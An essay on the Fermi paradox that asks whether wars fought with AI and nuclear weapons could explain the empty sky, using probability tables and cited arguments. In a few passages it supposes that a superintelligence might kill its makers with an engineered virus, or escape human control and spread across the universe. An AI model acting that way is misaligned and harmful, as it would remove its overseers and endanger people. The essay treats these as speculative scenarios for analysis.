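If civilizations give off detectable signals for only 100 to 200 years, the galaxy would have just one or two detectable civilizations at any time. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of radio signals. Large radio telescopes see only a small patch of sky at once, and stray signals like Earth's would be hard to detect even from nearby stars.

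A short L doesn't explain why no alien machines are seen, because L covers only the years in which a civilization uses radio. If 1 percent of civilizations left behind an AI that lasted a billion years and never left its home system, then at 0.01 new civilizations a year, about 100,000 of these AIs would exist now. There could be far more if they traveled, and Garrett writes that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) also points out that the short window may apply to biological civilizations, but their machine successors ought to be visible.

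Garrett argues that AI would be lost along with its makers only if it still needed them, and finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would. A superintelligence might, for example, get rid of its makers with an engineered virus, which would leave the computers and power plants undamaged. Garrett also describes a nuclear war before superintelligence, which could leave no civilization for astronomers to see. The virus wouldn't explain why they see none, because it would leave behind a machine civilization.

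### AI that astronomers would see

The visibility objection goes back at least to 2010, when Hanson credited it to Katja Grace in *Beware Future Filters*. Grace had just finished an undergraduate thesis on the Great Filter. Hanson writes that if hostile AIs had spread, "we'd see the paperclips out there", referring to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

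Hanson then narrowed a list of possible catastrophes to those that would leave nothing to see, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian government that ends growth.

Grace explains the reasoning in more detail in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. An AI that escaped human control and spread across the reachable universe would have passed every step of the Great Filter. If humanity is about to build such an AI, it must be roughly the first to do so among the civilizations whose light has had time to reach Earth, because otherwise another civilization's AI would already have rearranged this part of the universe. All the hard steps would then have to lie in humanity's past.

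If a war destroys a planet's AI systems along with their makers, no AI is left that could be seen from elsewhere. But to explain why we see no alien civilizations, such wars would have to have happened on other planets too, with few enough exceptions that we would see none of the survivors.

### How many exceptions the sky allows

Garrett's optimistic figures imply one new civilization in the galaxy every century, or 100 million over 10 billion years. The true rate would have varied, and the earliest stars had little time to produce intelligent life, but halving the total would barely change the argument.

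Nearly all of these civilizations would have had time to reach the Solar System. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, estimates that self-copying probes traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light could colonize the galaxy in about 20 million years, which is 0.2 percent of 10 billion years.

Let *s* be the share of civilizations that leave an expanding AI, and C the number of civilizations that have ever arisen. If their fates are independent, the chance that none of them left one is:

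chance of none = (1 − s)^C ≈ e^(−sC)

The table uses 100 million civilizations.

| Share that leave an expanding AI | Expected number of expanding AIs | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 90% |

So an empty galaxy is plausible only if *s* is near or below one in 100 million. Even if such wars destroyed both AI and its makers on 99.99 percent of planets, that would still leave 10,000 civilizations that might expand.

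Suppose each of 100 million civilizations spends 200 years, the top of Garrett's range, in danger of such a war before its AI can maintain itself. For only one civilization to get through, the risk of war would have to be about 9 percent every year. At 1 percent a year, about 13 percent would get through, or 13 million civilizations.

Humanity has gone 81 years since the first use of nuclear weapons without a war of this kind. At a risk of 9 percent a year, only about one civilization in 1,700 would last that long. Humanity's survival is weak evidence against such a high risk, partly because a civilization that had destroyed itself could not look back at its record.

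Counting other galaxies makes the requirement stricter. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies where a civilization had turned most of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no obvious cases. If 1,000 galaxies had each produced 100 million civilizations, and none had filled its galaxy with machines, *s* would have to be around one in 100 billion.

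### If civilizations are rare

If few civilizations ever arise, we need war much less to explain why we see none. The next table shows the largest *s* that still gives an even chance that no civilization in the galaxy ever left behind an expanding AI.

| Civilizations that ever arose | Largest share that could leave an expanding AI |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 144 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
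| 10,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 29% |

According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Sandberg and colleagues suggested in 2018 that estimates of how often life begins are uncertain by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Current science is therefore compatible with a high chance that humanity is alone in the universe.

If only ten civilizations ever arose, wars would have to stop about 93 percent of them, which is far easier to believe than wars stopping all but one in 144 million. But then we would see no alien civilizations mostly because so few arose. Starting with ten civilizations instead of 100 million cuts the number by a factor of ten million, while wars that stop 93 percent of those ten cut it by a further factor of only about 14.

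The Great Filter can consist of many steps, though, so war need not account for all of it. Hanson notes in *Beware Future Filters* that astronomers can see more than 10²⁰ stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so the steps together must cut the number by at least 20 factors of ten. By his calculation, if a tenth of the filter, or at least two of those factors of ten, is still ahead, humanity's chance of spreading is less than 1 percent.

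Wars could therefore ruin 99 of every 100 civilizations that reach humanity's stage and still account for only a tenth of the filter. Anyone worried about humanity's future would have good reason to care about such wars, even though they would explain very little of why no alien civilizations are seen.

### Why such wars might be common

According to Bostrom, a filter ahead of humanity would probably have to be a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that leads almost all of them to disaster. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes don't fit, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to avoid them.

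Wars fought with AI and nuclear weapons might explain why we see no alien civilizations. Atoms split the same way everywhere, so any species with suitable ore and enough knowledge of physics could build a bomb. Natural selection favors success in competition for resources, so intelligent species may often form rival groups. Like human governments, those groups would have reason to automate their weapons, because they would fear that an enemy might act faster.

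Alien AI might also often be as fragile as Earth's. Any dense computer needs power and cooling, and if specialization makes production cheaper on other planets as it does here, a few factories might make most of the chips. All of this generalizes from Earth, the only known example.

Another, more abstract argument for large filters in humanity's future uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for reasoning about one's own existence that favors theories under which more observers are in one's situation. Suppose that under one theory the galaxy has produced a single civilization at humanity's stage, and under another it has produced 100 million and wars stopped the rest. SIA multiplies the odds of the second theory by 100 million. Someone who had given it odds of one in a billion would raise them to one in ten.

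Hanson reports that Grace's thesis found that all three of the main ways to reason about such questions make future filters more likely than they would otherwise seem. But many people reject one of the three, the self-indication assumption (SIA), partly because it draws such strong conclusions from so little evidence. SIA also favors the war explanation no more than any other theory in which many civilizations exist but we see none, such as one in which alien machines are common but hard to see.

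### Why some civilizations would escape

Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, considers nuclear war unlikely to be the Great Filter because the filter must stop almost every civilization. Some civilizations could escape nuclear war in several ways.

Civilizations would probably differ greatly. Some might have a single government when they invented nuclear weapons, or a second habitable planet close by. Others might find the weapons much harder to build. On Earth, 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors use. It decays faster than the more common uranium-238, so on a planet whose uranium was two billion years older, the share would be only about 0.14 percent. A civilization there might well develop AI before it had many bombs.

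Even a small share of safer civilizations would undermine the explanation. Suppose war destroyed 999 of every 1,000 civilizations along with their AI, and the remaining one faced a 1 percent risk each year for 200 years. About 13,000 of the galaxy's 100 million civilizations would still survive.

A war can also leave part of a planet intact. On Earth, a well-equipped southern country that stayed out of the fighting could keep some AI running, and its people might eventually rebuild the chip industry. The same could happen on any planet where distance or neutrality protected some of the inhabitants.

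Even a slow recovery could leave a species time to reach Earth. Bostrom points out that some planets are billions of years older than ours, so a species could fail a thousand times before succeeding and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. He lists nuclear war among possible catastrophes with no recovery, but he means a war fought with far larger stockpiles than existed in 2008.

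A war that killed every member of a species might only delay the rise of an advanced civilization on its planet. Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters* argues that Earth should remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years. Killing all life is very hard, and if enough survived a war, evolution would have time to produce another species as advanced as humans. If that took 100 million years, Earth could have time for about 15 more such species. Each might face the same danger, but such wars could explain why no alien civilizations are seen only if they destroyed all of these species, along with their AI.

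Hanson concludes that too much coordination may be as likely a filter as too little. A world government might forbid colonists to leave because it feared losing control of them, and could keep the ban for as long as its civilization lasted. Such a civilization could avoid war and still never be seen. But the ban would be hard to maintain for millions of years, and, like war, bans would need to occur almost everywhere to explain why no civilizations are seen.

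Such wars could explain why we see no alien civilizations only if they stopped every one from expanding. As Bostrom puts it, "it takes but one match to start a fire", and a single expanding civilization could fill the galaxy however many others had failed.

### When the makers die out slowly

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what machines would do without the people who built them. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, holds that the machines would stop once falling birth rates had ended humanity. In Dougan's model, if global fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, the population falls to about 10 million by the mid-2500s and to 10,000 around the year 3000.

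Dougan expects the same to happen to other intelligent species, since medicine, contraception and comfortable lives would also give them fewer reasons to have children. Dougan takes the absence of their machines from the sky as evidence that machines never become conscious.

The absence of visible alien civilizations doesn't support that conclusion by itself, since we would also see none if intelligent life had never arisen elsewhere. Slow depopulation is also less likely than war to destroy both a civilization and its AI systems, because the civilization would have centuries to automate its mines, power plants and chip factories, and a shortage of workers would give it a strong reason to do so. A war could destroy the factories and kill the skilled workers before the automation was finished.

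### Quiet probes

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion about advanced machines in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Ivliev considers civilizations whose AI can run, repair and extend an industry beyond the home planet with little help from its makers, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. Ivliev argues that civilizations past it would send at least a few quiet probes, largely because the probes would be so cheap.

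Launching a probe would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. The computing equipment at OpenAI's Abilene campus could use that much electricity in 15 hours. By launching one probe a year, a civilization could reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars that Ivliev counts within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, their number could reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.

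Ivliev also considers what would make this worth doing. Let *p* be the chance that a disaster destroys everything in one star system, V the value of survival, and *c* the cost of sending probes as backups. Sending them makes sense when:

p × V > c

Because *c* is so small, a modest risk is enough. The astronomer Sergei Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI might see galactic expansion as a waste, because much of the appeal of expansion is prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational AI could still want backups, and that some civilizations would want them even if most didn't.

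Self-copying is the weakest part of this scenario. A probe that only has to reach another star is much simpler than one that can also make processors and engines out of an asteroid. One reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that the smallest set of machines able to sustain itself might be too large to fit in a starship. In reply to a similar worry, Ivliev says that probes wouldn't need to copy themselves fully and could rely partly on spares and salvage. But spares run out, and without copying, a program that sends one probe per star would reach only nearby stars.

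If the probes did spread, they might be very hard to notice. Ivliev expects them to be small, use little power and stay inactive for long periods. This weakens the visibility objection, because the empty sky is evidence only against AIs that astronomers would have seen. If one surviving AI in 1,000 expanded visibly, about one civilization in 100,000 could have left an expanding AI without making the empty sky surprising. That is a thousand times the earlier limit, but it still allows very few survivors. Raising the limit much further would mean attributing the empty sky mainly to AIs being hard to detect, which would leave little for war to explain.

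Ivliev takes the apparent absence of probes near Earth as evidence that no old civilization close enough to reach us developed autonomous space industry. Wars before that stage could explain why. But hardly anyone has looked for such probes, and Ivliev acknowledges that a small inactive one could easily escape notice. Davies and Wagner have suggested searching detailed images of the Moon, where an object could lie undisturbed for a very long time. A single ancient probe there would show that at least one civilization's machines had got past the danger of such a war.
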